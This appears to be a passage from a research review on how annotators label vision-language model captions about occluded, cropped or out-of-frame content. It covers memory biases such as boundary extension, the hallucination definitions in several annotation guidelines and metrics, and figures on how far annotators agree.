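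Boundary extension adds only what lies just beyond the edges of the view, according to *Boundary Extension in Face Processing* (2017). Drawings from another study give a rough idea of the distance. In *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* (2012), Mullally, Intraub and Maguire found that healthy participants drew the main object at 61% of its original area on average. If a person remembered a whole photograph at that scale, the view would be about 28% wider and taller, or 14% more at each edge. For a picture showing a metre of the suited man from top to bottom, that would add about 14 centimetres below the waist. An annotator might therefore remember seeing more of his jacket than the picture shows, but not his shoes.

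### Seven patients who made the error less

Mullally and colleagues focused on seven people with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The hippocampus is important for memory and for representing space, and these patients had great difficulty imagining coherent scenes. If boundary extension comes from building a larger scene around the picture, the patients should make the error less than healthy people and so remember the picture's edges better.

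The patients were more accurate than the healthy participants on all three tests. In one, participants saw the same photograph twice, a quarter of a second apart, and judged whether the second view was closer, the same or farther away. Healthy participants wrongly called it closer in 61% of trials, and the patients in 31%. The patients correctly answered "the same" in 62% of trials, and healthy participants in 33%. In the drawing test, the patients drew the main object at 73% of its original area, and healthy participants drew it at 61%. In the last test, participants felt a scene without seeing it and then replaced its borders by touch. Healthy participants enclosed an area 13% too large, while the patients' average was slightly too small and not reliably different from the true area.

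The group had only seven patients, but the tests were quite different and all gave the same result. Ordinary forgetfulness would not explain it, because that should have made the patients less accurate. In the repeated-photograph test, healthy participants were also more confident when they wrongly said "closer" than when they correctly said "the same", so asking annotators for their confidence would not reliably catch the error.

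When asked to imagine stepping back from the camera, the patients named about as many things as the healthy participants did, and the things suited the place. But they rarely said where those things would be, making 0.4 references to space on average against the healthy participants' 2.3, and most reported that they could not visualise anything. Knowing what is likely to lie beyond an edge is therefore at least partly separate from the spatial extension that causes the memory error. A caption about the suited man's shoes depends on that knowledge, so an annotator could accept it without making a boundary error.

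### Scenes that shrink

Intraub and colleagues later found that people sometimes remember wide-angle pictures as showing less than they did, an error now called boundary contraction. Researchers had long treated the opposite error, boundary extension, as the normal case. Hall and Geng report that Wilma Bainbridge and Chris Baker then tested more than 1,000 images on 2,000 people. People tended to remember close-ups of a central object as showing more than they did, and distant views with scattered objects as showing less. *Characterizing internal models of the visual environment* (2025) describes one interpretation, that memory shifts a scene towards a typical viewing distance.

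The amount of meaningful content may matter too. Greene and Trivedi (2023), in *Spatial Scene Memories Are Biased Towards a Fixed Amount of Semantic Information*, showed 360 people 120 photographs twice each and asked whether the second showing was closer or farther away, with no option to answer "the same". Of the pictures, 97 extended, 22 contracted and one did neither. Depth alone accounted for 64% of the variation between pictures, with deeper scenes less likely to extend.

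To measure content, Greene and Trivedi used descriptions that 1,112 other people had written to distinguish each picture from similar ones. They scored the descriptions on length, word variety and how closely related the words were in meaning. Pictures with little content by this measure tended to extend and those with a lot tended to contract, but adding the measure to depth raised the explained variation only to 68%. Nobody judged whether the descriptions were true, so this study, too, provides no direct evidence about how people evaluate captions.

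The viewer's task can also change the error. Hall and Geng showed two groups of 36 students the same 15 scenes. Both groups tried to remember the scenes, but one also searched each scene for a named object, such as toilet paper. A few minutes later, both groups drew what they could recall. Independent raters judged that 62% of the searchers' drawings showed contraction, compared with 45% of the other group's. Searchers were less likely to draw objects that were farther from the search target.

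Annotators often work like the searchers, because they look for an object that the caption names. If they then judged the caption's next sentence from memory, they might reject an object that was near the edge of the picture. Boundary extension would instead make them more likely to accept something just outside the frame.

On average, people may not be biased towards remembering a scene as either wider or narrower than it was. Westebbe, Liang and Blaser (2024), in *The Accuracy and Precision of Memory for Natural Scenes*, filmed three 90-metre walks through parks in Boston and took a series of still scenes from each. On each trial, the 107 participants saw one scene for half a second, then moved forwards or backwards along the filmed route to find it again. Someone who remembered too wide a view should have chosen a point further back along the path, and someone who remembered too narrow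 a view should have chosen one further forward.

The average error for each route was between 1 and 16 centimetres, and none of these averages differed reliably from zero. Individual answers were typically a few metres off, but about equally in both directions. This is strong evidence against a general tendency to remember too much, at least for park scenes. Individual scenes could still have been biased, because those remembered as too wide and those remembered as too narrow could have cancelled out. A project therefore could not correct its annotators' labels by assuming that they all remember pictures as too wide.

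### When the picture stays on the screen

Boundary extension and contraction are errors of memory, so they matter less if annotators can see the picture while they judge the caption. Czigler and colleagues hold that extension does not occur while the picture is in view. An annotator who is unsure whether the photograph showed a man's belt can look at its lower edge. The risk is greater when the picture disappears before the caption appears, or when people label captions from memory.

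The error might persist to some extent even while the picture is on the screen, because it has appeared across a single eye movement and annotators look back and forth between the picture and the text. Someone who reads a long caption and judges several sentences without looking back is relying on memory. None of these studies tested that situation, but looking back at the picture before each judgement would be an easy precaution.

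Looking again helps less with hidden objects. The covered triangle still looks whole while the viewer stares at it, and most people who watched the completion tricks three times still didn't know how they worked.

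## What annotation instructions say about unseen content

The people who run a labelling project define what counts as a hallucination, usually with a few examples, and annotators apply that definition to sentences its writers did not foresee. These include most claims about hidden hands and cropped legs. Instructions cover wrong colours, wrong numbers and misread signs in detail, but seldom mention things that another object hides or that the frame cuts off. Annotators have to judge claims about these things from the general wording, and small differences in that wording can change the verdict.

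### The SHEEP guidelines

In August 2026 Mickus and colleagues published unusually full instructions with SHEEP, their dataset of labelled answers to questions about images. Annotators see an image, a question and an answer, and mark the words in the answer that the image does not support. The instructions define a hallucination as text that is "inaccurate, or more specific than it should be, given the provided image".

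For unseen content, the part about being too specific matters most. If a picture ends at a man's waist, the caption "He wears black shoes" may be accurate, but it is more specific than it should be because it names a colour.

The examples show roughly how much inference is allowed. Annotators should mark "This is a beach in Thailand" if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, which could be in dozens of countries. They should leave "This is a street in Paris" unmarked if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, because that is a "plausible visual inference". The tower is strong evidence of Paris but not proof, since Las Vegas has a half-size copy, so the standard must allow a small chance of error.

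Annotators should mark the word "teacher" unless the image makes the man's job very clear, for instance by showing him in front of a classroom of students. In "This restaurant serves Mexican food", they should mark "Mexican" if the restaurant could serve something else and nothing in view, including the food, identifies the cuisine. The most permissive example is "He looks sad because he lost his job". Annotators should accept this if the man's face and posture support the sadness and the picture also shows, say, a termination notice or him packing his office belongings into a box. This evidence is enough even though no photograph can show why someone is sad and the man lost his job before this one was taken.

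The same reasoning applies to the woman with the raised cup, although none of these examples involves a hidden object. Her forearm and the cup in mid-air are at least as strong evidence of a grip as a box of belongings is of a lost job, so "she is holding a cup" should pass.

Other parts of the guidelines are harder to apply to the woman. Annotators should mark anything that refers to something "not present in the image", and label it as invention if it "does not exist in the image". Her hand exists in the scene, but it's unclear whether a hand behind a cup is "in the image". If a caption mentioned her fingers, an annotator could follow the guidelines and either mark the word as invention or accept it by analogy with the Eiffel Tower.

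Annotators must also mark only the characters that someone would have to change or delete to make the answer correct. In "He wears black shoes", that could mean "black" alone, since a man in a suit is very probably wearing shoes. An annotator who thinks the picture gives no evidence about footwear would mark "black shoes". The single-word marks on "teacher" and "Mexican" suggest the narrower choice, but the guidelines do not settle the question.

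Annotators have no "unsure" label. They can use a comment box to report that they are especially uncertain, but they still have to mark the words or leave them unmarked. They also had a briefing and a shared list of questions and answers, which may have settled cases that the published guidelines leave open.

Mickus and colleagues mention disagreement over whether an answer may draw on knowledge from outside the picture, and cases where only annotators with the right background can infer a claim. They decided against separate categories for these cases and told annotators to follow the definition, which leaves the case of Chudnoff's birdwatcher and novice unresolved.

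Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), who later trained detectors on the SHEEP labels, write in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* that the definition leaves considerable uncertainty about specialised knowledge that is hard to verify. They found that annotators had marked some correct inferences about where a photograph was taken, although the image in principle supported them. They don't report how often this happened, but these cases suggest that the Paris example did not give annotators a shared idea of how strong a visual clue must be.

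For part of SHEEP, people wrote answers with deliberate mistakes. Their instructions required each mistake to be discoverable from the image, without an internet search. This probably keeps out most false claims about things beyond the frame, because nothing in the picture would show they are false.

### Two accounts of hedging

In the main text of the SHEEP paper, Mickus and colleagues exempt expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like" because they consider them desirable. In the guidelines, however, they tell annotators to leave the uncertain phrase unmarked but to judge whether the image supports the claim it qualifies.

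The difference affects the labels for "Perhaps he wears black shoes". Someone who had read only the main text would expect no marks on it, but an annotator following the guidelines would ignore "perhaps" and mark "black". The two accounts are compatible if the main text means only that annotators should leave the words "it looks like" unmarked, though it would be odd to call hedging desirable and then treat a hedged claim exactly like an unhedged one. The annotators worked from the guidelines, so the guidelines are better evidence of what the labels mean.

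A screenshot of the annotation tool shows a model's description of the contents of a fridge, including containers that "likely hold yogurt or other creamy foods". The lower part is described as not fully visible but seeming to hold more condiments or small packages. Under the guidelines, "likely" and "seems" make no difference, and the annotator has to decide whether the picture supports the claims about yogurt and condiments. If the tubs are closed and unlabeled, it probably doesn't support the claim about yogurt. The remark that part of the fridge is out of view is true and should stay unmarked.

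Ignoring hedges stops a model from avoiding labels by putting "possibly" before every guess. But it also means that "he is standing" and "he may be standing" always get the same verdict. If the picture makes standing somewhat more likely than sitting, only the first sentence overstates the evidence, and the labels cannot record that difference. Training a model on these labels would not favor the more careful sentence.

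### Different tests for people and models

Developers often give a model the same job as the annotators, but its instructions can define hallucination differently. Mickus and colleagues used verdicts from the model Gemma 3 to help choose which answers annotators would see, though not as final labels. They describe its prompt as closely matching the human guidelines, but the prompt defines a hallucination as text that "contradicts the image". A mention of black shoes doesn't contradict a picture that stops at the waist, so it wouldn't count under that definition. However, the same prompt also lists objects that are "not present in the image at all" as a type of hallucination, which would include the shoes. The prompt therefore supports either verdict.

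*ZINA* (2026), a system for finding and correcting hallucinated words, has the opposite mismatch. Its developers asked 211 crowdworkers to find errors of six types: spatial relations, attributes, objects, numbers, named entities and text in the scene. An annotator could check all the examples by looking. If a caption mentions a blue apple and the apple is another colour, the annotator should click on "blue". The instructions contain nothing about inference, hidden parts or hedges. The model, however, is prompted to find any word that the image does not support.

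A crowdworker could reasonably leave "black shoes" unmarked because nothing in the picture contradicts it, while the model should flag it because nothing in the picture supports it. Since the developers test the model against human labels, it could lose points for following its prompt correctly. The six types also leave out actions, so a crowdworker who doubted that the man was standing would have to mark "standing" as an attribute or a spatial relation, or leave it unmarked.

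### Conflict, implication and direct evidence

Other researchers ask annotators to look for conflicts with the image. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had annotators read conversations between a model and an automated questioner and look for segments that were "wrong / conflicting / irrelevant regarding the image". If a man's feet are out of frame, "He wears black shoes" does not conflict with the image, and an annotator cannot tell whether it is wrong.

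In practice, the labels seem to cover more than claims that conflict with the picture. In one published example, the question was which of several computers was the right one for setting up a printer. The picture showed three monitors, with nothing to indicate which computer was right. The model chose the one with the black monitor and gave a reason about contrast and visibility. Li and colleagues list this as hallucinated reasoning. Nothing visible shows that the model chose the wrong computer, so the fault is that it chose without any basis in the picture.

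*Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) allows more inference, defining a hallucination as information "not explicitly present or implied" in the image or the preceding conversation. It does not specify whether "implied" has its ordinary or its logical sense. In the ordinary sense, a forearm behind a raised cup implies a hand holding it, and a suit may imply shoes, but hardly black ones. In the logical sense, a picture implies only what must be true if the picture is accurate. Even "she is holding a cup" would fail that standard, because the cup could be hanging from a wire.

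They had less need to, because they wrote the definition mainly for prompting GPT-4 to insert errors into correct captions. An inserted error can be obvious, such as a kangaroo hopping past some zebras. They also gave the definition to human annotators, who judged model-written descriptions, where borderline inferences are more likely. Oddly, the definition's reference to conversation also means that if a user had already mentioned the man's black shoes, a model could repeat the claim without hallucinating, whatever the picture showed.

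*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition, using "contextual hallucination" for unsupported inferences about emotions, ongoing actions or surroundings that are "not directly evident in the image". The definition isn't an instruction to annotators, but it shows what a rule against inference would look like. Holding a cup is an ongoing action, and the woman's grip is well supported without being directly evident. An annotator could therefore accept the caption because the grip is supported, or mark it as a hallucination because the grip isn't directly evident. The claim that the man lost his job would be more likely to be marked under this definition than under the SHEEP guidelines.

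### Checking captions against a list

Some projects avoid the question of inference by comparing the caption with a list of objects known to be in the picture. Li and colleagues gave their annotators such a list, with locations, along with several captions of the same image. They also used CHAIR, the automatic metric that would flag "people" in a sentence about an empty park. One version of it is

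CHAIR = (number of mentioned objects missing from the list) / (number of mentioned objects).

Suppose a caption mentions a man, a suit and shoes, but the list contains only the man and the suit. One of the three objects is missing, so the score is 1/3. The score would be the same if the man's bare feet were visible or if the caption hedged. "She is holding a cup" gets a perfect score if the woman and the cup are on the list, because the score doesn't depend on whether she is holding it.

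The score also depends on which kinds of object the list covers. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used a version that counts only the 80 object categories labelled in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. These include cups and ties but not hands or shoes, so this version would count neither the woman's hidden hand nor the man's footwear.

A list can also include things the annotator can't see. If someone labels a full-length photograph and a developer then crops it at the waist, the shoes are still on the list. Yu and colleagues similarly warn that developers often crop training images at random, which can remove objects that the accompanying text mentions, so the model may learn to describe things that are not there. They stopped cropping images for this reason, which means they were treating an object outside the frame as absent even though it had been in front of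 the camera.

Where no list exists, object detectors can stand in for one. Sun and colleagues combined the confidence scores of three detectors, called YOLO-World, Grounding DINO and TagCLIP, to estimate the probability *p* that a mentioned object is in the picture:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.73 + 2.67 × YOLO-World + 1.61 × Grounding DINO + 2.27 × TagCLIP.

If all three detectors return zero for an object, *p* is about 15%. The suited man's shoes, his legs and a snake at his feet would all get this value. The formula does not account for what the rest of the picture makes likely, so it cannot distinguish objects that are almost certainly there from absurd guesses.

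### The first instructions

The instructions from 2023 have some of the same gaps. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* introduced M-HalDetect, a dataset in which ten annotators sorted parts of image descriptions into four classes:

- "Accurate" text mentions objects that exist in the image and describes them correctly, and any relationships "can be accurately inferred from the image".
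- "Inaccurate" text mentions objects that do not exist in the image, describes objects wrongly, or offers an implausible interpretation.
- "Analysis" is for reasoning and interpretation that is more subjective and has no visual grounding.
- "Unsure" is a last resort.

The woman's grip on the cup is a relationship an annotator can infer, so that caption is accurate. "He is standing" is harder to judge. It could count as analysis because it is a plausible interpretation, or an annotator who can't decide might choose "unsure".

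The choice between "analysis" and "unsure" had a large effect on training. For the simpler of their reward models, the researchers merged "analysis" into "accurate" and counted any sentence with an "unsure" part as inaccurate. Two annotators with nearly the same doubts about the man's legs could have given the model opposite labels. Unmarked words also counted as accurate, so an annotator who overlooked a claim about something out of view in effect labeled it accurate. The merged model gave analysis very high scores, and the researchers preferred a version that kept it as a separate class.

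Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to choose the better of two responses. They described hallucinations as inaccuracies "unsupported by the image content or real-world knowledge". This could mean that a claim needs support from both sources, or that either is enough, in which case general knowledge about suits might excuse the black shoes. They also told crowdworkers that an assistant should express its uncertainty without misleading the user. Crowdworkers should therefore prefer "his shoes are out of view but may be black" to "he wears black shoes". Unlike the SHEEP guidelines, this gives credit for honest hedging, but choosing between two responses doesn't produce a judgment of either sentence on its own.

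An example from Sun and colleagues shows how much standards have changed. A photograph contains the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and the reference answer is an inference that the place is an airport in Houston. After training, the model's answer was the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport, which Sun and colleagues present as more helpful. Houston has a second major airport, so unless something else in the picture identified this one, an annotator using the SHEEP guidelines would have to mark the name as too specific.

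Yu and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite the hallucinated parts of a response instead of labelling them. This works well when the picture shows the right answer, such as the time on a clock. But an annotator who objects to "black shoes" because the shoes are not visible has no correct colour to substitute, and can only delete or weaken the claim. The researchers also say that a model describing a kitchen falsely mentioned items that suit the scene but are "not shown in the image", including a range hood. This wording does not distinguish a hood that is missing from the visible wall from one that might be above the top edge of the picture.

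### Recording visibility without a verdict

Computer-vision researchers have a longer history of labelling partly visible things. They often record visibility separately, so annotators don't have to choose between "there" and "not there".

COCO does this for the human body. Annotators can mark up to 17 points on each person, such as wrists, knees and ankles, and each point has a flag. A flag of 2 means the point is visible, 1 means it is not visible but the annotator has given its position, and 0 means it has no label. If the cup hides the woman's wrist, an annotator can estimate where it is and flag it with a 1. The suited man's knees and ankles are outside the frame, so they get a 0. COCO's scoring leaves out points flagged 0, so guessing where they are doesn't affect a model's score.

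PASCAL VOC, an older dataset, flags whole objects as occluded or truncated. An object is occluded when something else hides a significant part of it, and truncated when the box around it doesn't cover its full extent, as with a person shown from the waist up. The suited man would be marked as truncated, which implies that there is more of him but doesn't describe it.

Annotators for TAO-Amodal, the video benchmark, go further and estimate how far the unseen part extends. They draw a box around the whole object, even where the box goes past the edge of the frame. For the suited man, the bottom of the box would depend on whether he was standing or sitting on a bar stool. Other frames of a video may show which, but an annotator with one photograph would have to guess.

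Hallucination labels have no equivalent of COCO's 1, so an annotator can't record that the picture supports the woman's grip without showing it. The "unknown" label used by Saito and colleagues is closer to COCO's 0, because their benchmark leaves out sentences with that label. Even the more detailed visibility records cover only where something is and how much of it shows, so an annotator couldn't use them to record the colour of a shoe below the frame.

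### Verdicts on the two pictures

The table shows how each rule applies to the woman with the cup and the man cropped at the waist. It assumes the man's posture makes standing likely but not certain. "Accept" means the annotator should leave the claim unmarked, and "mark" means the claim counts as a hallucination. "Unclear" means the annotator has to guess because the rule's wording is ambiguous.

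| Rule | "She is holding a cup" | "He is standing" | "He wears black shoes" | "Perhaps he wears black shoes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickus and colleagues, guidelines | Accept | Unclear | Mark | Mark |
| Mickus and colleagues, main text | Unclear | Mark | Mark | Accept |
| Mickus and colleagues, prompt for the model | Accept | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Li and colleagues, conflict with the image | Accept | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
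| *ZINA*, instructions to crowdworkers | Accept | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sun and colleagues (2025), direct evidence | Unclear | Mark | Mark | Unclear |
| Jiang and colleagues, present or implied | Accept | Unclear | Mark | Unclear |
| CHAIR, list of objects | Accept, without checking "holding" | Accept, without checking "standing" | Mark if the vocabulary includes shoes | Same as without "perhaps" |
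| *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* | Accept | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sun and colleagues (2023), comparison of responses | Accept | Unclear | Unclear | Better than without "perhaps" |

The main text of the SHEEP paper has its own row because Mickus and colleagues state there that factual claims annotators cannot verify from the image are hallucinations. They do not mention the exception for plausible visual inference, so someone who read only that sentence could not be sure that the woman's grip was acceptable.

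Most of the rules allow the claim about the grip, but none clearly allows the claim about the black shoes. The verdict on the shoes is unclear mainly when a rule is worded in terms of errors or conflict, because annotators must then decide whether a claim that nobody can check is an error. Stating whether unsupported claims count as errors would remove most of that doubt.

"He is standing" would still be difficult to judge, because the picture gives it some support. The instructions use words such as "plausible", "implied" and "very clearly" to describe how strong the evidence must be, without specifying how likely a claim must be. An annotator who is 80% sure that the man is standing could accept the caption as a plausible inference or mark it as too specific.

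## How far annotators agree about unseen content

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often independent annotators give the same label. It shows whether people judge borderline cases such as "he is standing" the same way. The projects below asked people to draw the hidden parts of objects, say which way to move a camera, and mark hallucinations in answers about images.

None of them reports a separate agreement figure for claims about occluded, cropped or out-of-frame content, so their results are only indirect evidence of how often annotators would agree about the woman's hand or the man's shoes.

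### Drawing the hidden parts of objects

*Semantic Amodal Segmentation* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people draw the same outline for an object when something covers part of it. The study used 500 photographs from BSDS, a standard collection for testing how well programs find edges and regions. For each photograph, five to seven people separately outlined every important object or surface, including the parts out of view. On average, each person outlined 7.3 regions per photograph and spent about two minutes on each region. Of the regions, 62% were partly hidden.

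To compare two people's outlines of a region, Zhu and colleagues divided the area that both outlines covered by the area that at least one covered. They used 0.5 as the threshold for counting two outlines as the same region. They then combined two shares into one score:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of one person's regions that match a region drawn by the other, and R is the same share for the other person. If one person outlined eight regions, the other outlined six, and five of them matched, P would be 5/8, R would be 5/6, and F would be 0.71.

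The median agreement score between annotators was 0.723 for whole regions, including hidden parts, and 0.756 for the visible parts alone. The median for the older BSDS outlines of the same photographs, which cover only visible parts, was 0.425. Zhu and colleagues attribute their higher scores mainly to clearer instructions about what to outline.

The measure is too lenient to establish that people agree about hidden parts almost as well as about visible ones, even though the drop from 0.756 to 0.723 is small. On average, 21% of a region was hidden. Suppose two people draw the visible 79% identically but put the hidden 21% in completely different places. Their outlines share 79 units of area out of 121, an overlap of 0.65, which still counts as a match. If two people draw the visible part identically and make the hidden part the same size, disagreement about the hidden part can prevent a match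 only when that part makes up more than a third of the region.

The score also depends on which objects people choose to outline. Two people who agreed about every hidden part would still score badly if only one of them outlined the bushes in the background. Zhu and colleagues calculated a separate score for edges, with a median of 0.795, but it covers only visible ones.

Annotators agreed most about objects that had simple shapes and were only slightly hidden. They tended to disagree more about objects that were heavily hidden or had many joints, and the woman's hand behind the cup is an example of both.

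### Why naming an object helps

The annotators had to name every region they outlined. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that people who can name something have a typical shape in mind for it, so they are more likely to share "a consistent prior on the occluded part". A prior is how probable someone considers a claim before looking at the picture. Two people who both call a brown shape behind a fence a dog will expect four legs and a tail, while someone who takes it for a rug will not.

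Zhu and colleagues report that naming made the outlines more consistent and better in practice, but give no figures comparing outlines drawn with and without names. Their other instructions may also have helped. Annotators had to order the regions by depth and outline whatever covered a hidden part, which made them think about how the scene was arranged.

People may also have agreed because they prefer simple shapes. Zhu and colleagues measured simplicity by comparing a region's area with the length of its outline:

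simplicity = √(4π × area) / perimeter

A circle scores 1, and a ragged shape scores much less. Whole regions averaged 0.834 and their visible parts 0.718, partly because a complete object usually has a simpler outline than the pieces of it that show around, say, a lamppost. But people who always fill a gap in the simplest way will agree with each other even when the object has an odd shape.

Some of the agreement came from the rules. Reviewers checked every picture and returned obvious errors, including regions where the annotator had outlined only the visible part, but they left the exact position of hidden edges to each annotator's judgement. The annotators therefore could not disagree about whether to fill in the hidden part of an object, which people labelling captions often disagree about.

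The rules also required annotators to stop drawing at the edge of the picture. Zhu and colleagues considered drawing beyond it especially difficult because no visible object hides the missing part. Their agreement scores therefore apply more to the woman's hidden hand than to the cropped man's legs, and not at all to his shoes.

### Which way to move the camera

In *Right this way*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied content outside the frame. They used VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people, with their questions about them. Many of these photographs cut off the thing the person was asking about. They selected about 1,400 questions that VizWiz lists as unanswerable and asked 26 annotators whether a different photograph might help.

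Annotators could choose to move the camera left, right, up or down. They could also recommend another change, such as zooming, rotating the camera or adjusting the exposure, or say that nothing would help. They explained each choice in one sentence.

If someone had photographed the suited man from the waist up and asked what colour his shoes were, most annotators would presumably choose "down", even if they had no idea of the colour. Agreement about where missing content is therefore doesn't imply agreement about what it is like, and the caption "he wears black shoes" makes a claim about both.

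Of about 1,400 questions, 521 received final labels: 291 where moving the camera could help and 230 where it probably could not. In the main text, Liu and colleagues say that annotators disagreed about the rest, which would be roughly 880 questions, or 63%.

The true rate of disagreement is probably lower than 63%. According to the appendix, the researchers kept only questions where the answer was to move the camera or that nothing would help. They therefore also dropped questions where the best advice was to zoom, rotate or change the exposure, but they do not report how many.

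The researchers divided the questions evenly among 26 people, so each labelled about 54 and each question initially had one label. These labels therefore cannot show how far the 26 people agreed. Four other people then checked the labels, noted errors and disagreements, and discussed them over two rounds. The researchers do not report an agreement coefficient, and the final labels would not be suitable for calculating one. If one checker argued that a sign continued to the left and the others accepted this, their later agreement would not be independent.

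Some of the disagreement may have had little to do with unseen content. Many VizWiz photographs are blurred or badly exposed, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which such faults led annotators to give different answers. Annotators also had to choose a single direction, so two people who agreed that a label was above and to the left of the frame could still answer differently, one choosing "up" and the other "left".

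Nobody could take a second photograph to find out who was right, so the 291 labels record only the annotators' shared judgement that moving the camera could help.

### Agreement in SHEEP

The SHEEP dataset is the closest of these projects to caption labelling. It contains 20,000 answers to questions about images, split equally among English, French, Italian and Chinese. Three people labelled each answer independently.

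Mickus and colleagues took 9,200 of the answers at random from the output of five models. They chose another 9,200 using a model that predicted each answer's type of hallucination, so that rarer types would be better represented. People wrote the remaining 1,600 with deliberate mistakes. Many of the images and questions are meant to confuse models, for example by showing a three-legged cat or asking about something that is not there. Agreement might be higher for captions of ordinary photographs.

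For the simplest judgement, whether an answer contains any hallucination at all, Mickus and colleagues used a version of kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this version, called free-marginal kappa, chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is one half. Kappa was 0.41 for the random answers, 0.46 for the preselected ones and 0.57 for those written by people. These values correspond to two annotators agreeing on about 71%, 73% and 79% of answers, and all three agreeing on about 56%, 60% and 68%. If they had tossed coins, all three would have agreed 25% of the time.

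The figure for human-written answers is surprisingly low, because the writers put a mistake in every answer and had to make it discoverable from the image. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a competition that used SHEEP, including those of a baseline program that never marks anything. When scored on overlap with the annotators' marks, this program gets a full score for an answer that no annotator marked and zero for any other. Its average for human-written answers ranged from 0.013 in English to 0.048 in Chinese, so at least one annotator had marked something in over 95% of them.

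All three annotators agreed on only about 68% of these answers. In the other third or so, some annotators marked something and others marked nothing. Either annotators missed many of the planted mistakes or they did not consider them hallucinations. Annotators could find these mistakes by looking, so much of the disagreement in SHEEP probably has nothing to do with unseen content.

### Which type, and which words

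Annotators also had to choose a type for every stretch of text they marked. Mickus and colleagues compared the types annotators gave to the first stretch each of them marked in an answer. For hallucinations, agreement on type was 0.43 for random answers, 0.50 for preselected ones and 0.63 for human-written ones.

Annotators often confused invention (describing something that is not in the image) with mischaracterization (wrongly describing something that is). These two categories account for most labels in the English training set, where *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams, reports 44.1% mischaracterization and 40.4% invention.

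Claims about unseen content could easily cause this confusion. The SHEEP guidelines classify a wrong activity, such as standing instead of sitting, as mischaracterization, but classify an imagined action that the image does not support as invention. Two annotators could therefore reject "he is standing" for the same reason but give it different types. The man is in the picture, which suggests mischaracterization, but nothing shows him standing, which suggests invention.

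Agreement on the exact words was even lower. For the preselected answers, it was 0.42 when the types could differ and 0.31 when they had to match. The table gives the figures for each language, with random and preselected answers combined.

| Language | Any hallucination | Type, given a hallucination | Exact words | Exact words and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
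| French | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Italian | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Chinese | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Annotators of French answers agreed least about whether there was a hallucination, while annotators of English answers agreed least about which words to mark. Agreement on whether there was any hallucination also varied with the model that wrote the answer, and was 0.50 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen3-VL. Mickus and colleagues point out that the advantage of human-written answers is within the range of these differences between models and languages.

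A mark from only one of the three annotators can be a careless error, but it can also come from a stricter standard or knowledge the other two lack.

### How scores treat a lone objection

A similar project without images shows how much an agreement score depends on the method. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had annotators compare models' answers with Wikipedia pages in 14 languages and highlight whatever the pages did not support. They measured agreement as

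agreement = total character marks / (number of annotators × characters marked by anyone).

Suppose three people label "He wears black shoes" in this way. One marks "black", another marks "black shoes", and the third marks nothing. Together they make 5 + 11 = 16 character marks out of a possible 33, so the score is 0.48. Two of the three object to the colour, but the score is not much above one third, the lowest possible with three annotators.

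On the test answers, agreement ranged from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. English had more annotators than most languages, and the researchers showed that having more annotators lowers this score. These figures are not directly comparable with SHEEP's. For example, SHEEP's score of 0.32 for exact words on Qwen3-VL's answers is below the minimum that the formula used here allows for three annotators.

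The annotators in the Wikipedia project could also settle doubts by consulting other Wikipedia pages when the main page did not mention something. An annotator judging the suited man has only one photograph to consult.

The two competitions also treated minority opinions differently when scoring detectors on overlap. The 2025 organisers counted a character as hallucinated only if more than half of the annotators had marked it, whereas in 2026 one annotator was enough. If one annotator in three marks "holding" in "she is holding a cup", a detector that leaves the word unmarked is correct under the 2025 rule but misses a hallucination under the 2026 rule. The 2026 organisers also used correlation scores that take account of how many annotators marked each character.

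### Three people who left a guess unmarked

An example in the 2026 overview shows how people can agree about a claim the picture may not support. The question was about a banner, and the model's answer described it as a protest sign whose symbols might suggest a critical stance towards the system or the policies being protested. The answer also described a yellow smiley face as possibly symbolising positive values or demands.

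All three annotators marked "smiley" and "positive", and two of them also marked "values or demands". Two marked the description of mathematical symbols. Nobody marked the claim about a critical stance, even though it interprets the symbols whose description two annotators had rejected.

The labels do not show why the annotators accepted the claim. They may have seen something else in the photograph that showed the protest was critical of the authorities, or they may have assumed it was because they knew that most protests are. The agreement score would be the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct.

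Vázquez and colleagues do not report agreement separately for claims of this kind, or for hidden and cropped objects. They give results by language and by the way Mickus and colleagues collected the answers, and the SHEEP paper adds results for each model. But the released data include the annotators' original marks, so someone could sort the claims in the answers by whether they concern occluded, cropped or out-of-frame content and calculate agreement for each group.

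### Agreement from a shared prior

Even a high agreement score for unseen content would not prove that the claims were grounded. Suppose annotators judge 100 pictures of men in suits, all cropped at the waist, and every caption says "he wears black shoes". If the annotators all expect a man in a suit to wear black shoes, they may accept every caption and so agree perfectly. If 40 of the men were wearing brown shoes, the annotators would all be wrong about those 40 captions, and adding more annotators with the same expectation would not reveal the problem.

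Annotators would agree perfectly if they all followed a rule to reject every claim about content outside the frame. Perfect agreement shows that they are applying the same standard, but not that the standard is good. For example, viewers of the film *Top Secret* who see only the boots would probably agree, wrongly, that a soldier is standing in them.

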